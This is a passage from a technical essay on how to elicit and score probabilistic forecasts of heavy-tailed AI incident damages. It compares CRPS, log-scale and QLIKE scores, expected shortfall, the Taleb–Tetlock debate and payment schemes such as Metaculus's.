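| Alarmist | more than +400% | $351,000 | 0.008 | 0.57 |
| Index 1.19 throughout | +4% | $74 | 0.000015 | 0.0008 |
| Capped at $1 billion | −21% | $45 | 0.00000003 | 0.034 |

In dollars, the alarmist scores much worse than the forecaster who reports an index of 2. The log scale corrects this by reversing the order, which agrees with the ordinary log score. It also reduces the bias towards thin tails. When the true index is 1.2, the dollar scale penalizes a report of 0.6 15 times as much as a report of 2.4, while the log scale penalizes it only twice as much.

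Scoring on the log scale barely penalizes the capped forecaster. The penalty for the cap is less than a five-hundredth of the penalty for the small error of reporting 1.19, compared with about 60% when scoring in dollars.

The ratio of one in 16 million overstates the problem, because taking logarithms also reduces the chance variation between incidents. On the log scale, the capped forecaster's average deficit would reach twice its standard error after about 85,000 incidents, compared with 110,000 on the dollar scale, so a scorer has almost no chance of catching this forecaster on either. The log scale does harm when the scorer has to choose between a forecaster with a good tail and a slightly wrong middle and one with the opposite faults, because it will almost always favour the one with the good middle.

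Whether to score forecasts in dollars or ratios depends on who will use them. A reinsurer pays claims in dollars, and Bracher and colleagues defend scoring raw counts in epidemics because it directs attention to the places with the most cases. A competition on deaths in armed conflict also scored raw counts. Someone who wants to know which forecaster understands AI incidents in general may prefer the log scale. A scorer can also add the dollar CRPS to c times the log-scale CRPS, where c is a fixed dollar amount. The sum is a threshold-weighted CRPS with weight 1 + c/x at damage x, which is proper, and the log part carries more weight at damages below c.

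### Incidents that cost nothing

Many AI incidents cost nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so forecasters usually add a constant to both the forecast and the outcome before taking logs. Bosse and colleagues added one case or death, and *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* uses the same transformation. One is a natural constant for counts, but for money it can mean one dollar or one million dollars, depending on the unit in which losses are recorded.

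Suppose that 60% of incidents cost nothing and the rest follow the Pareto example. One forecaster says that 50% cost nothing and is right about the distribution of the rest. Another gets the 60% right but wrongly reports a tail index of 2 for the costly incidents. If the scorer adds one dollar to each loss before taking logs, the first forecaster's penalty is 21 times the second's. If the scorer adds one million dollars, the first forecaster's penalty is only twice the second's. The choice of constant therefore determines how much errors about zeros count relative to errors about the tail.

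Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting the effect of several constants and choosing one that matches the user's priorities. As a rule of thumb, the constant makes little difference for amounts more than five times its size. For damages, a floor is easier to explain. The scorer raises every amount below, say, $100,000 to that figure before taking logarithms. This gives amounts below the floor zero weight and keeps the score proper. A separate yes-or-no question can cover whether the incident costs anything.

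### Scores that adjust to each forecast

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, proportional to the spread of the true distribution, worsens the score by the same amount however large that spread is. The ordinary log score has this property. The difference between two forecasts' log scores also stays the same under any increasing transformation of the amounts, so comparing two forecasts gives the same result in dollars or in logarithms.

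Their scaled CRPS has the property too, and like the CRPS it needs only random draws from the forecast:

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

The first term divides the average distance to the outcome by the forecast's own spread, so a forecaster who gives a wider spread is penalized less for each dollar of error. The second term is a penalty that grows with the spread. Apart from constants, the formula comes from a general method that divides a proper score by s, its expected value under the forecast, and adds ln s. If t is the best possible expected score under the true distribution, the new expected score is at least t/s + ln s. This bound is lowest at s = t, so an honest forecast still has the best expected score.

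Bolin and Wallin tested the scores on 500 simulated series whose volatility changed over time. The scaled CRPS and the log score picked the correct model about equally often, and the CRPS did considerably worse.

The scaled CRPS also penalizes the capped forecaster much more heavily. The penalty, 0.034 in the table, is about 40 times the penalty for reporting an index of 1.19. The cap reduces the forecast's spread from $8.6 million to $6.1 million, and the score depends directly on that spread.

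This advantage appears only over a long record. The capped forecaster scores better on every incident below $7.1 million, which is about 90% of them. Over a whole record, the honest forecaster scores better almost exactly when the average loss exceeds $5.3 million. In records with no loss above $1 billion, the expected average is $4.5 million, so the capped forecaster usually scores better. The scaled CRPS also requires forecasts with a finite mean.

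*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) applies the same scaling to the threshold-weighted CRPS, which makes it scale invariant for the part of the distribution above the threshold. The paper tests this on simulated water levels for Lake Superior and for Lake Michigan-Huron, whose yearly maximum levels vary about twice as much as Superior's. One model overstated the variation by half on Lake Superior, and the other made the same error on Lake Michigan-Huron. The weighted CRPS strongly favored the first model, while the scaled version favored each about half the time.

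The choice of score sometimes mattered on real data. For extreme rainfall in the north-eastern United States, every score led to the same conclusion. For air pollution in the Italian region of Piedmont, the more complex of two models did slightly better on the weighted CRPS at thresholds of 15 and 30 micrograms per cubic metre, but the simpler model did better on the scaled version.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think that users who care about extremes will rarely want scale dependence. That may be true of rainfall, since towns with heavier rain build larger drains, but it is less convincing for an insurer, who pays for a $1 billion loss in dollars. The scaled tail score is also easier to exploit when no loss exceeds the threshold, because a forecaster gains about 1.15 per incident each time they divide their exceedance probabilities by ten, and they can do this without limit.

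### Quantiles, ladders, curves and samples

Before anyone can score a distribution, the forecaster has to write it down. The Pareto example shows what each format leaves out.

A list of quantiles is compact and converts easily between scales, because the 90% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90% quantile. However, it doesn't describe how losses are distributed above the highest quantile. In the Pareto example, 46% of the expected damage comes from losses above the highest of the 23 quantiles used by the COVID-19 hubs, and 68% comes from losses above the 90th percentile. Karger and colleagues asked for only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. To combine whole distributions, they fitted a curve to each person's answers, so the shape beyond the 90th percentile came partly from the choice of curve. They also capped growth at 10% a year so that outliers would not dominate, although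 some AI experts had forecast growth well above that.

A ladder of exceedance probabilities asks instead for the chance of a loss of at least $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and so on. The wrong forecasters' answers then look quite different:

| Loss of at least | Honest | Index 2 throughout | Alarmist | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 16 |
| $100 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 250 |
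| $1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 320 | 1 in 4,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 | 0 |

Anyone who reads the answers, including the forecaster, can easily see the zero in the last column, but detecting it from the score would take 85,000 incidents or more. The range above the top rung is still open-ended, which causes trouble when money depends on the score.

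The spacing of the rungs determines the units of the score. Because the CRPS adds up Brier scores, thresholds at equal steps of Δ dollars give

CRPS ≈ Δ × (sum of the Brier scores at the thresholds)

If each threshold is ten times the one before, the thresholds are evenly spaced on a log scale. The unweighted sum of their Brier scores then approximates the CRPS of the base-ten logarithm of damages, which measures error in orders of magnitude. A platform that averages the Brier scores of questions about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion is therefore scoring forecasts on a log scale, even if unintentionally.

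The approximation needs enough thresholds in the right places. On the base-ten scale, the exact penalty for reporting an index of 2 is 0.018. Thresholds that start at $10 million and rise by factors of ten give only 0.003, because most of the gap between the two curves is at smaller amounts. Thresholds at $2 million, $5 million, $10 million, $20 million, $50 million and so on, with each Brier score weighted by one third, give 0.016. Thresholds every $1 million up to $10 billion would require 10,000 questions.

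Platforms can also let people draw a density or shape one with sliders. This produces a complete distribution, but the tail depends on the interface. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, a study of inflation expectations, asks participants for a minimum and a maximum and then gives them two sliders for the mean and the variance. That seems reasonable for inflation, but for damages the required maximum would make every participant assign zero probability to any larger loss.

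Samples suit simulation models. A modeller can add up the simulated losses in each year to get a distribution of yearly totals, which isn't possible with only quantiles for single incidents. But 1,000 draws from the Pareto example will usually contain no loss above $1 billion. Even a perfect model can therefore produce a forecast that leaves out the tail, unless the modeller draws far more samples or supplies a formula for the largest losses.

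### Which form people answer best

The experimental evidence slightly favours the ladder. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* tested two ways of eliciting a distribution. One fixed the probability and asked for the matching amount, as a quantile question does. The other fixed the amount and asked for the probability, as the ladder does. Fixing the amount gave slightly but consistently better accuracy and precision, and fewer contradictory answers. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

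Wright (1988), in *Empirical comparison of subjective probability elicitation methods*, had business students state probabilities directly and also use bisection, in which people repeatedly split a range into equally likely parts. The directly stated probabilities were significantly more accurate.

The main argument against a ladder is that someone has to choose its amounts, and the choice may suggest to forecasters which amounts are plausible. Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, avoid preset amounts by asking for several single-number predictions, each with its own incentives. Together the answers reveal the distribution without participants having to state a probability. That helps people who find probabilities confusing, but answers near the middle of the distribution would again give little information about billion-dollar losses.

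The interface also affects accuracy. When people copy a curve on a screen, drawing it with a mouse tends to work better than typing a number for each bar. But copying a visible curve is much easier than deciding whether 1 in 4,000 incidents or 1 in 40,000 causes a $1 billion loss. A platform could help by showing the probability at each loss threshold as an expected number of incidents a year. At 400 incidents a year, those two answers mean an average of one such loss every ten years or one every hundred.

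## Can forecasters be asked for the expected damage directly?

An insurer may need only the mean of the damage distribution. In the Pareto example, the mean is $6 million per incident, so an insurer that covers 400 incidents a year pays out $2.4 billion in an average year. If it charged the median of $1.8 million per incident, it would collect about $710 million. A government considering a rule that would prevent one incident in ten also needs the mean, to estimate that the rule would avoid about $240 million in damage in an average year.

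Asking for the mean might also expose the capped forecaster, who treats every loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion and so reports a mean of $4.74 million.

### The trouble with "best estimates"

A request for the expected damage has to specify the mean, and the score has to reward reporting it. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averaged about 1. A statistician who knew how the data arose always reported the true mean for that day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist won under the absolute error and the absolute percentage error, and the optimist won under the relative error, which divides the error by the forecast. The statistician won only under the squared error.

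Each of these scores rewards reporting a different feature of the distribution. The next table shows the report with the best average score in the Pareto example, where x is the report and y is the damage.

| Score | Formula | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | \|x − y\| / y | $1.4 million |
| Absolute error | \|x − y\| | $1.8 million |
| Relative error | \|x − y\| / x | $32 million |

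None of them is the mean. The absolute percentage error favours the lowest number, and businesses often use it. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

### Scores that reward the mean

The usual score for a mean is the squared error, (x − y)². In the Pareto example, each tenfold band of losses adds about six times as much to the average squared error as the band below it. The average is therefore infinite whatever the forecaster reports, so an honest report has the same expected score as an absurd one. The same happens for any tail index of 2 or less, because the variance is infinite.

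A simple fix is to drop the part of the squared error that doesn't depend on the forecast. The squared error expands to x² − 2xy + y², where x is the forecast and y is the damage, and only y² has an infinite average. If the expected damage is 6, the remaining x² − 2xy averages x² − 12x, which is lowest at x = 6. This score is still in squared dollars, so if frauds cost 100 times as much as chatbot errors, they count 10,000 times as much in an average over both.

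Many other scores reward the mean. Leonard Savage found the general form in 1971:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

Here φ is any curve that bends upwards and φ′ is its slope. The penalty is the height of the curve above its tangent at x, measured at the outcome y. Apart from φ(y), which the forecaster can't influence, the outcome enters only through the term φ′(x) × y. Averaging over outcomes therefore replaces y with the true mean μ, and a report x costs this much more than an honest one:

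φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x)

This is the height of the curve above the tangent at μ. The height is never negative, and if the curve has no straight stretches, it is zero only at x = μ. Under mild smoothness conditions, Savage's theorem also implies that no other kind of score rewards the mean for all distributions.

Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. Choosing φ(x) = −ln x gives

S(x, y) = y/x − ln(y/x) − 1

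Econometricians call this score QLIKE and regularly use it to judge forecasts of market volatility, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes. Its expected value is finite in the Pareto example, because that requires only a finite mean and a finite average logarithm. The score depends only on the ratio of damage to forecast, so forecasts that are off by the same factor score the same, whether the incident is a fraud or a chatbot error. An incident with no damage makes the logarithm infinite, but the scorer can drop the terms without x and use y/x + ln x.

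The honest forecaster's expected QLIKE score is 0.96. The capped forecaster's is 0.03 higher, or about 3% worse, whereas the capped forecaster's expected CRPS was worse by only one part in 95,000. QLIKE also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. Reporting half the true mean raises the expected score by 0.31, and reporting double raises it by 0.19. Squared error penalizes the double report four times as much as the half.

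### One large loss decides the comparison

A 3% gap in the expected score looks easy to detect, but it isn't. For two reports a and b, the φ(y) terms cancel, and the difference between the scores is

S(a, y) − S(b, y) = constant + y × ( φ′(b) − φ′(a) )

The difference between two forecasters' scores is a straight line in y, so it has the same tail index as the damage itself, whatever curve the scorer chooses. Under QLIKE, the capped report's score minus the honest report's is 0.044y − 0.235, with y in millions of dollars and lower scores better. The capped forecaster scores better on every incident below $5.3 million, which is 87% of them, but by at most 0.19. On a single $50 billion loss, the capped forecaster scores worse by about 2,200, which is more than their total gain on 11,000 incidents.

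If each forecaster always reports the same number, the comparison depends only on the average recorded loss. The honest forecaster wins if that average is above $5.3 million, and the capped forecaster wins if it is below. Other scores in Savage's family move the dividing line slightly, to $5.4 million for the squared error, but it always lies between the two reports. So the score gives no more information about the mean than that average does.

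That average is unreliable. If the variance is finite, quadrupling the number of incidents halves the average's typical error. With a tail index of 1.2, the typical error shrinks in proportion to the number of incidents to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as many incidents. The average is also usually too low, because most records contain too few enormous losses. The capped forecaster is ahead more often than not until the record has about 65,000 incidents, which takes about 160 years at 400 a year. Standard tests of whether one forecaster beats another don't apply here, because they compare the average difference with its standard error and the difference has infinite variance.

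In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) suggest treating any quantity with a tail index of 2.5 or less as not forecastable in practice, because its average settles too slowly. By that standard, expected AI damage isn't forecastable even under the thinner-tailed forecast, which has an index of 2. The rule seems too strict for someone who has to set a premium anyway, but it fairly describes how little one can learn about the premium from a track record.

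### What data can't rule out

Assuming a Pareto distribution makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose each incident also has a one in a million chance of causing a $6 trillion loss. The expected damage doubles to $12 million. But a record of 100,000 incidents, or 250 years' worth, has a 90% chance of containing no such loss, in which case it would not reveal the higher mean.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Their theorem applies to any set of distributions with finite means that includes a distribution for every possible mean and every mixture of its members. If a test of whether the mean equals some value gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in the set, it also detects a wrong value at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at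 random 5% of the time.

The proof uses the same trick as the $6 trillion loss. Suppose a distribution with mean m is mixed with a second one that has a tiny probability. However tiny that probability is, a large enough mean in the second distribution moves the overall mean to any chosen value. Making the probability small enough also brings the chance that all n incidents come from the original distribution as close to 1 as desired, so the test must behave almost exactly as it would if the mean were still m.

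Because damages can't be negative, a hidden rare loss can only raise the mean. That doesn't help an insurer who is worried about high means. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, states that for non-negative quantities, no finite sample gives a useful upper confidence bound for the mean without further restrictions.

For any one distribution with a finite mean, the average loss eventually converges and the honest forecaster scores best, but no number of incidents is enough for all such distributions. So a platform can't promise that its best-scoring forecaster after 10,000 incidents probably has the best estimate of the mean, unless it assumes something about losses that nobody has seen.

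### Infinite means and explicit limits

If the tail index is 1 or less, the expected damage is infinite, so no finite report of it is honest. Under QLIKE, a larger report then scores better than a smaller one by an infinite margin on average, so a forecaster who believes in such a tail has an incentive to keep raising the number. This could happen in practice, since the two Metaculus forecasts of AI disasters implied an index between 0.2 and 0.5.

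The practical fix is to ask for the expected damage up to a stated limit, counting every loss above the limit as equal to it. The scorer applies the same limit to the outcome. The resulting mean is always finite, and any of the scores above can reward it. But for a very heavy tail the answer depends heavily on the limit:

| Limit per incident | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5.2 million | $28 million |
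| $10 trillion | $5.8 million | $122 million |
| $100 trillion | $5.9 million | $195 million |

The last limit is roughly the world's yearly output. With an index of 0.8, raising the limit from $10 trillion to that figure raises the expected damage by 60%, so a forecaster who gives "the expected damage" without stating a limit has still assumed one.

A limit also makes forecasts easier to test. At a limit of $10 billion, the honest forecaster reports $5.21 million and the capped forecaster reports $4.74 million. It takes about 73,000 incidents for that gap to reach twice the standard error of the average loss. A lower limit makes testing quicker by ignoring the losses that caused the disagreement, and at $1 billion the two reports are identical. Ignoring losses above $1 billion is reasonable for an insurer whose policies pay at most that much, but not for a government, which has to deal with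 the rest.

### The average of the worst cases

An insurer also has to survive bad outcomes, and the mean isn't enough to work out how much capital that requires. For this, bank and insurance regulators use a high quantile, called value at risk in finance, and the expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In the Pareto example, the 99% quantile is $46 million and the expected shortfall at the 99% level is $278 million. The capped forecaster has the same quantile but an expected shortfall of $153 million. Like the mean, the expected shortfall is infinite when the tail index is 1 or less.

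Gneiting proved that the expected shortfall, like the tail index, isn't elicitable. An example using the average loss in the worst half of cases shows why. Under distribution A, the loss is always $3 million. Under distribution B, it is $6 million a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. The worst half of cases under B is split evenly between $6 million losses and zeros, so its average is $3 million, the same as under A.

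If the loss is drawn from A or B with equal chance, it is $6 million in one eighth of cases, $3 million in half and zero in the rest. The worst half then contains all of the $6 million losses and three quarters of the $3 million ones, and its average is $3.75 million. A score that rewarded honest reports would make $3 million the best report under both A and B. That report would then also be best under the mixture, because the expected score there is the average of the expected scores under A and B. But the honest report under the mixture is $3.75 million, so no such score exists.

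In 2009 Gneiting thought it unclear how to compare forecasts of expected shortfall. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, solved the problem by asking for two numbers, the expected shortfall and its quantile. They proved that the two are elicitable together, although other researchers had conjectured that this would not work in general.

One score of this kind follows from a general formula that Fissler and colleagues give for losses. The forecaster reports a 99% quantile v and an expected shortfall x. For each incident, the scorer calculates

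t = v + 100 × (amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero)

and charges t/x + ln x. This is the QLIKE score with t in place of the damage. The factor of 100 is 1 divided by the 1% of cases that count as the worst. The average of t is lowest when v is the true 99% quantile, and at that point it equals the expected shortfall. Any other v raises the average of t and so the penalty, and once v is right the best x is the average of t.

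The table gives each forecaster's reports and how much worse their expected scores are than the honest forecaster's. The alarmist overstates the chance of losses above $100 million.

| Forecast | Expected damage | QLIKE penalty | Expected shortfall, 99% | Joint score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $6.00 million | 0 | $278 million | 0 |
| Index 2 throughout | $2.00 million | 0.90 | $20 million | 12.6 |
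| Alarmist | $33 million | 0.90 | $2.3 billion | 1.3 |
| Index 1.19 throughout | $6.26 million | 0.0009 | $300 million | 0.003 |
| Capped at $1 billion | $4.74 million | 0.030 | $153 million | 0.22 |

Both scores penalize the cap much more than the small error in the tail index, whereas the CRPS did the opposite. But the joint score has the same problem as scores for the mean. When two forecasters give the same quantile, the difference between their scores grows linearly with the amount by which a loss exceeds that quantile. The capped forecaster scores better on every incident below $48 million, which is 99% of them, so the final ranking depends on the same few enormous losses.

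### Taleb and the superforecasters

If expected damage is so hard to score, a platform might ask instead for something it can score, such as the chance of a loss above $1 billion. Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock argued for ten years about whether that is a sensible substitute. Tetlock is a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified unusually accurate amateurs, whom he called superforecasters.

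In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished yes-or-no bets, which they called binaries, from exposures whose size varies. They warned that using binaries to hedge such exposures "can be disastrous".

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, worked out the mathematics. Let P(x) be the chance that the loss exceeds x. People often summarize the danger beyond a threshold K as K × P(K), the size of the threshold times the chance of passing it. But the contribution of losses above K to the expected damage is

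K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K to infinity

For thin tails the second term is small. For a normal distribution, the sum of the two terms is only 14% larger than the first term at a threshold that 1 outcome in 100 exceeds. For a Pareto distribution, the sum is α/(α − 1) times the first term at every threshold, which is 11 times for α = 1.1 in Taleb's table. In the Pareto example with K at $1 billion, the first term is about $250,000 per incident and the second is $1.26 million, about five times as large.

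The probability and the expected damage can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the mean stays at $6 million while the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 3, the chance of a loss above $6 million falls from 31% to 7%, but the expected damage from such losses rises from $4.1 million to $5.6 million.

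Taleb also objects to words such as "collapse" and "disaster" in forecasting questions. Under a heavy tail, these events have no typical size, so nobody can know how large a fixed payout would have to be to cover one. In 2007 Morgan Stanley tried to hedge against a real estate collapse with a position that gained from a mild decline and lost heavily from a severe one.

In 2020, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade". They said that Brier scores suit yes-or-no events but not the underlying quantities, and that anyone assessing tail risk should use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations.

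Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments never aimed to measure tails. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and its question writers chose events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival teams and a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

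They consider the two programmes complementary because better forecasters detect more real threats for the same number of false alarms, and policymakers then choose how many false alarms to accept. On illustrative curves based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for regular forecasters. They treat Taleb's programme as an argument for accepting more false alarms. They add that nobody can avoid probabilities altogether, because even someone who wants precautions against every possible catastrophe has to judge some, such as the Large Hadron Collider causing a disaster, too unlikely to act on.

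Tetlock and colleagues also make large concessions in their reply. They expect the gains from superforecasting to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody had tested the method on tail risks. For questions about how many people a war might kill, they recommend forecasting whole distributions and scoring them with the log score.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny that the 2013 paper called the approaches complementary, and say that being good at predicting P(K) "provides no information" on the expected damage above K. They add a new result for cases where the probability itself is uncertain. In a Pareto tail, the loss exceeded with probability p is proportional to p to the power −1/α, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of that loss is infinite whenever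 the tail index α is 1 or less. They put the tail index for pandemics and wars in that range, and conclude that forecasts of tail events in conflicts are not compatible with probability theory.

They end by asking whether it makes a difference in any practical situation if a forecaster refines the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the record of Taleb's hedging strategies. The rejoinder answers that a single track record proves nothing, but then asks why superforecasters aren't rich, which is also a question about a track record.

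### How far a ladder of probabilities gets

Taleb is right about a single threshold, and the reply doesn't dispute the mathematics. But "no information" is too strong. Both terms in the formula for expected damage consist of exceedance probabilities, so a forecaster who knows P(x) for every x above K also knows the expected damage. Taleb concedes in a footnote to his 2019 paper that an infinite series of binary bets would reproduce an open-ended payoff.

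The South China Sea challenge also has an answer. If the likely size of the conflict stays the same, raising its chance from 15% to 17% raises the expected loss by 13%, and an insurer would raise the premium accordingly. Likewise, raising the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected damage by ten. Both calculations assume that the likely size stays the same, which a yes-or-no tournament never tests. Tetlock's curves can't test it either, because they count a $1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss as one hit each.

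The infinite error in the rejoinder comes from allowing probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster's 1 in 4,000 probability might be ten times too high, the corresponding loss could be $1 billion or $6.8 billion, which is a large but finite error. Threshold probabilities remain valid under a heavy tail because they exist for every tail index, even when the mean does not.

A full ladder of exceedance probabilities determines the mean, but a close estimate can take many rungs. The probabilities at two neighboring rungs set upper and lower bounds on the area under the curve between them, without any assumption about its shape. If every rung doubled the amount and the ladder never ended, honest answers would show only that the expected damage in the Pareto example is between $4.4 million and $8.7 million. Spacing the rungs 10% apart would narrow this to between $5.7 million and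 $6.3 million, but covering just the amounts from $1 million to $10 billion would take 97 questions. Assuming a smooth power-law curve between rungs reduces the number of questions to a handful, though the estimate then depends partly on that assumption.

Losses above the top rung of the ladder are a bigger problem. In the Pareto example, losses above $10 billion account for 16% of the expected damage, and losses above $1 trillion still account for 6%. The top rung would have to be at $10 quadrillion, about 100 times the world's yearly output, to leave only 1% of the expected damage above it. Forecasters also have little incentive to report their true probabilities for the top rungs, because the Brier score barely penalizes them for reporting zero.

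Extreme value theory, which Taleb prefers, estimates the risk of larger losses by extrapolating from the largest on record. That may work for wars and pandemics, which have centuries of data, but AI incidents have no such record. Also, no scoring rule can reward forecasters for honestly reporting the tail index alone.

A platform could instead add one question at the top of the ladder: if a loss exceeds $10 billion, how large will it be on average? The correct answer in the Pareto example is $60 billion, while a forecaster who thinks the tail has an index of 2 beyond that point would say $20 billion. Scoring only the incidents that exceed a threshold is usually improper, but Gneiting shows that it is proper here because the question is only about those incidents. At 400 incidents a year, the first loss above $10 billion would occur after about 158 years on average. Until then, the question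 is useful mainly because forecasters have to state a number that others can dispute.

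## How can forecasters be paid when damages have no upper limit?

To turn a score into a payment, a platform has to decide how much money each point is worth. Suppose it pays $1,000 per incident, minus $100 for every million dollars of CRPS. In the Pareto example, the honest forecaster earns $571 on average, but owes the platform about $3,400 after a $50 million loss and about $998,000 after a $10 billion loss.

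Deducting less money per point doesn't cap the forecaster's losses. If the platform deducts only 10 cents per million dollars of CRPS, a $10 billion incident costs the forecaster about $1,000, but a $1 trillion incident still costs about $100,000. The lower rate also cuts the penalty for wrongly reporting a tail index of 2 to only 1.4 cents per incident. Penalties under the log score have no upper limit either.

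Paying nothing whenever the formula gives a negative number would make the scheme improper, as capping the log score did in the FluSight Challenge. Under the $100 scheme, the honest forecaster would earn nothing on the costliest 4% of incidents, and could earn more on the rest by pretending that those 4% can't happen.

### A score between 0 and 1

Forecasters can be paid according to the threshold-weighted CRPS, a weighted sum of Brier scores. If the weights w(x) are positive at every possible amount of damage and add up to one, the score is an average of Brier scores between 0 and 1, so it also stays between 0 and 1 however large the damages are. A forecaster who reports F when the truth is G scores worse on average by ∫ w(x) (F − G)² dx. Because no weight is zero, this difference is zero only if F and G are the same, so the score is strictly proper, even for distributions with an infinite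 mean.

The platform can now pay $1,000 × (1 − score), which is always between $0 and $1,000. An equivalent method is to draw one threshold at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and pay according to the Brier score for whether the loss exceeded it.

For the Pareto example, one suitable weight is 0.1 × x^(−1.1), with x in millions of dollars and at least 1. It falls so slowly that half of the total lies above $1 billion. The table shows how much less each wrong forecaster earns per incident than the honest one. The last wrong forecaster gives the honest forecast, but with 1/10,000 of the probability moved to a loss of $100 trillion.

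| Forecast | Expected damage | Average loss per incident, out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Index 2 throughout | $2.00 million | $3.78 |
| Alarmist | $33 million | $0.60 |
| Index 1.19 throughout | $6.26 million | 0.13 cents |
| Capped at $1 billion | $4.74 million | 0.0001 cents |
| 1/10,000 moved to $100 trillion | $10 billion | 0.0007 cents |

Choosing other weights barely helps, because the capped forecaster's probabilities are never wrong by more than 1 in 4,000, and under any weights the penalty can't exceed the square of that error. At 400 incidents a year, the penalties total at most 2.5 cents.

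### What a limit on payments costs

The last row of the table illustrates a problem with every proper score between 0 and 1. The λ/(1−λ) bound implies that a forecaster who moves 1/10,000 of the probability to any outcome, however large, loses at most 1/9,999 of the maximum payment, or 10 cents out of $1,000. But that move can raise the stated expected damage without limit. An insurer that wants to justify a high premium, or a campaigner who wants to alarm a regulator, could therefore raise that figure almost for free.

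If damage has no upper limit but payments do, a platform can't reward forecasters for reporting the expected damage. Under any score that rewards the mean, the difference between two reports' scores grows linearly with the damage, so payments can stay within a limit only if they don't depend on the report. The platform can still reward forecasts of expected damage if it counts each incident's damage only up to a stated limit, such as $10 billion.

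Limited payments also give forecasters little reason to do research. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, study a forecaster who can buy a piece of evidence before reporting. The platform's payment to the forecaster must lie between 0 and 1 for every outcome, so the forecaster never has to pay the platform, a condition economists call limited liability. Liu and Saona look for the proper scoring rule under which the forecaster would buy the most expensive evidence.

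With two possible outcomes, the best rule is close to a simple bet on whether the event is more or less likely than everyone thought beforehand. Suppose that payments can't exceed $1,000, that a loss above $1 billion has a 1 in 4,000 chance, and that research would reveal for certain whether it will happen. A bet on the loss pays $1,000 if it happens, and a bet against it pays about 25 cents if it doesn't. Without research, either bet pays 25 cents on average. With perfect research, the forecaster expects 50 cents, so even perfect research adds only 25 cents per incident to the expected payment.

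Asking one question about a whole year is much cheaper than asking about each incident. A loss above $1 billion occurs in about one year in ten, so perfect research on the yearly question, with the same $1,000 limit, would be worth about $96. Separate questions about 400 incidents would give nearly the same incentive but expose the platform to payments of up to $400,000.

The rule that best rewards research pays the same for every report above the starting probability, so it doesn't distinguish a forecaster who says 1 in 2,000 from one who says 1 in 20. To get careful tail probabilities, a platform has to accept weaker incentives for research or pay for the research separately.

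### How Metaculus handles the tail

Metaculus uses limits of this kind on a version of the log score in which higher is better. According to its *Scores FAQ*, as of August 2026, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast on a continuous question and restricts how sharply a forecast can peak. Its Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat distribution, therefore runs from −230 to +183.

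Metaculus wrote out the formula in an April 2024 version of the page:

Baseline score = 100 × ( ln f(y) − ln b ) / 2

Here the question's range has length 1, f is the forecast density, and b is the baseline density, which is 1 if both ends of the range are closed. At the minimum density of 0.01, the formula gives −230.

The density floor matters a lot for rare losses. Suppose that a question about damage per incident runs from $1 million to $1 billion on a logarithmic scale. Above about $270 million, the honest forecast's density in the Pareto example is below 0.01, so most of the probability there comes from the floor. Forecasters whose true density there is below the floor do best by adding nothing to it, so they all end up with the same forecast for that range. If the range is in plain dollars instead, the floor spreads about 1% of the probability evenly up to $1 billion, which adds about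 $5 million to the honest forecast's expected damage of $6 million.

The more serious problem is that Metaculus doesn't collect any density beyond the edge of the range. If the upper end is open, forecasters can put probability above it, but Metaculus scores a loss there as a yes-or-no question, using only the total probability that the forecaster placed above the bound.

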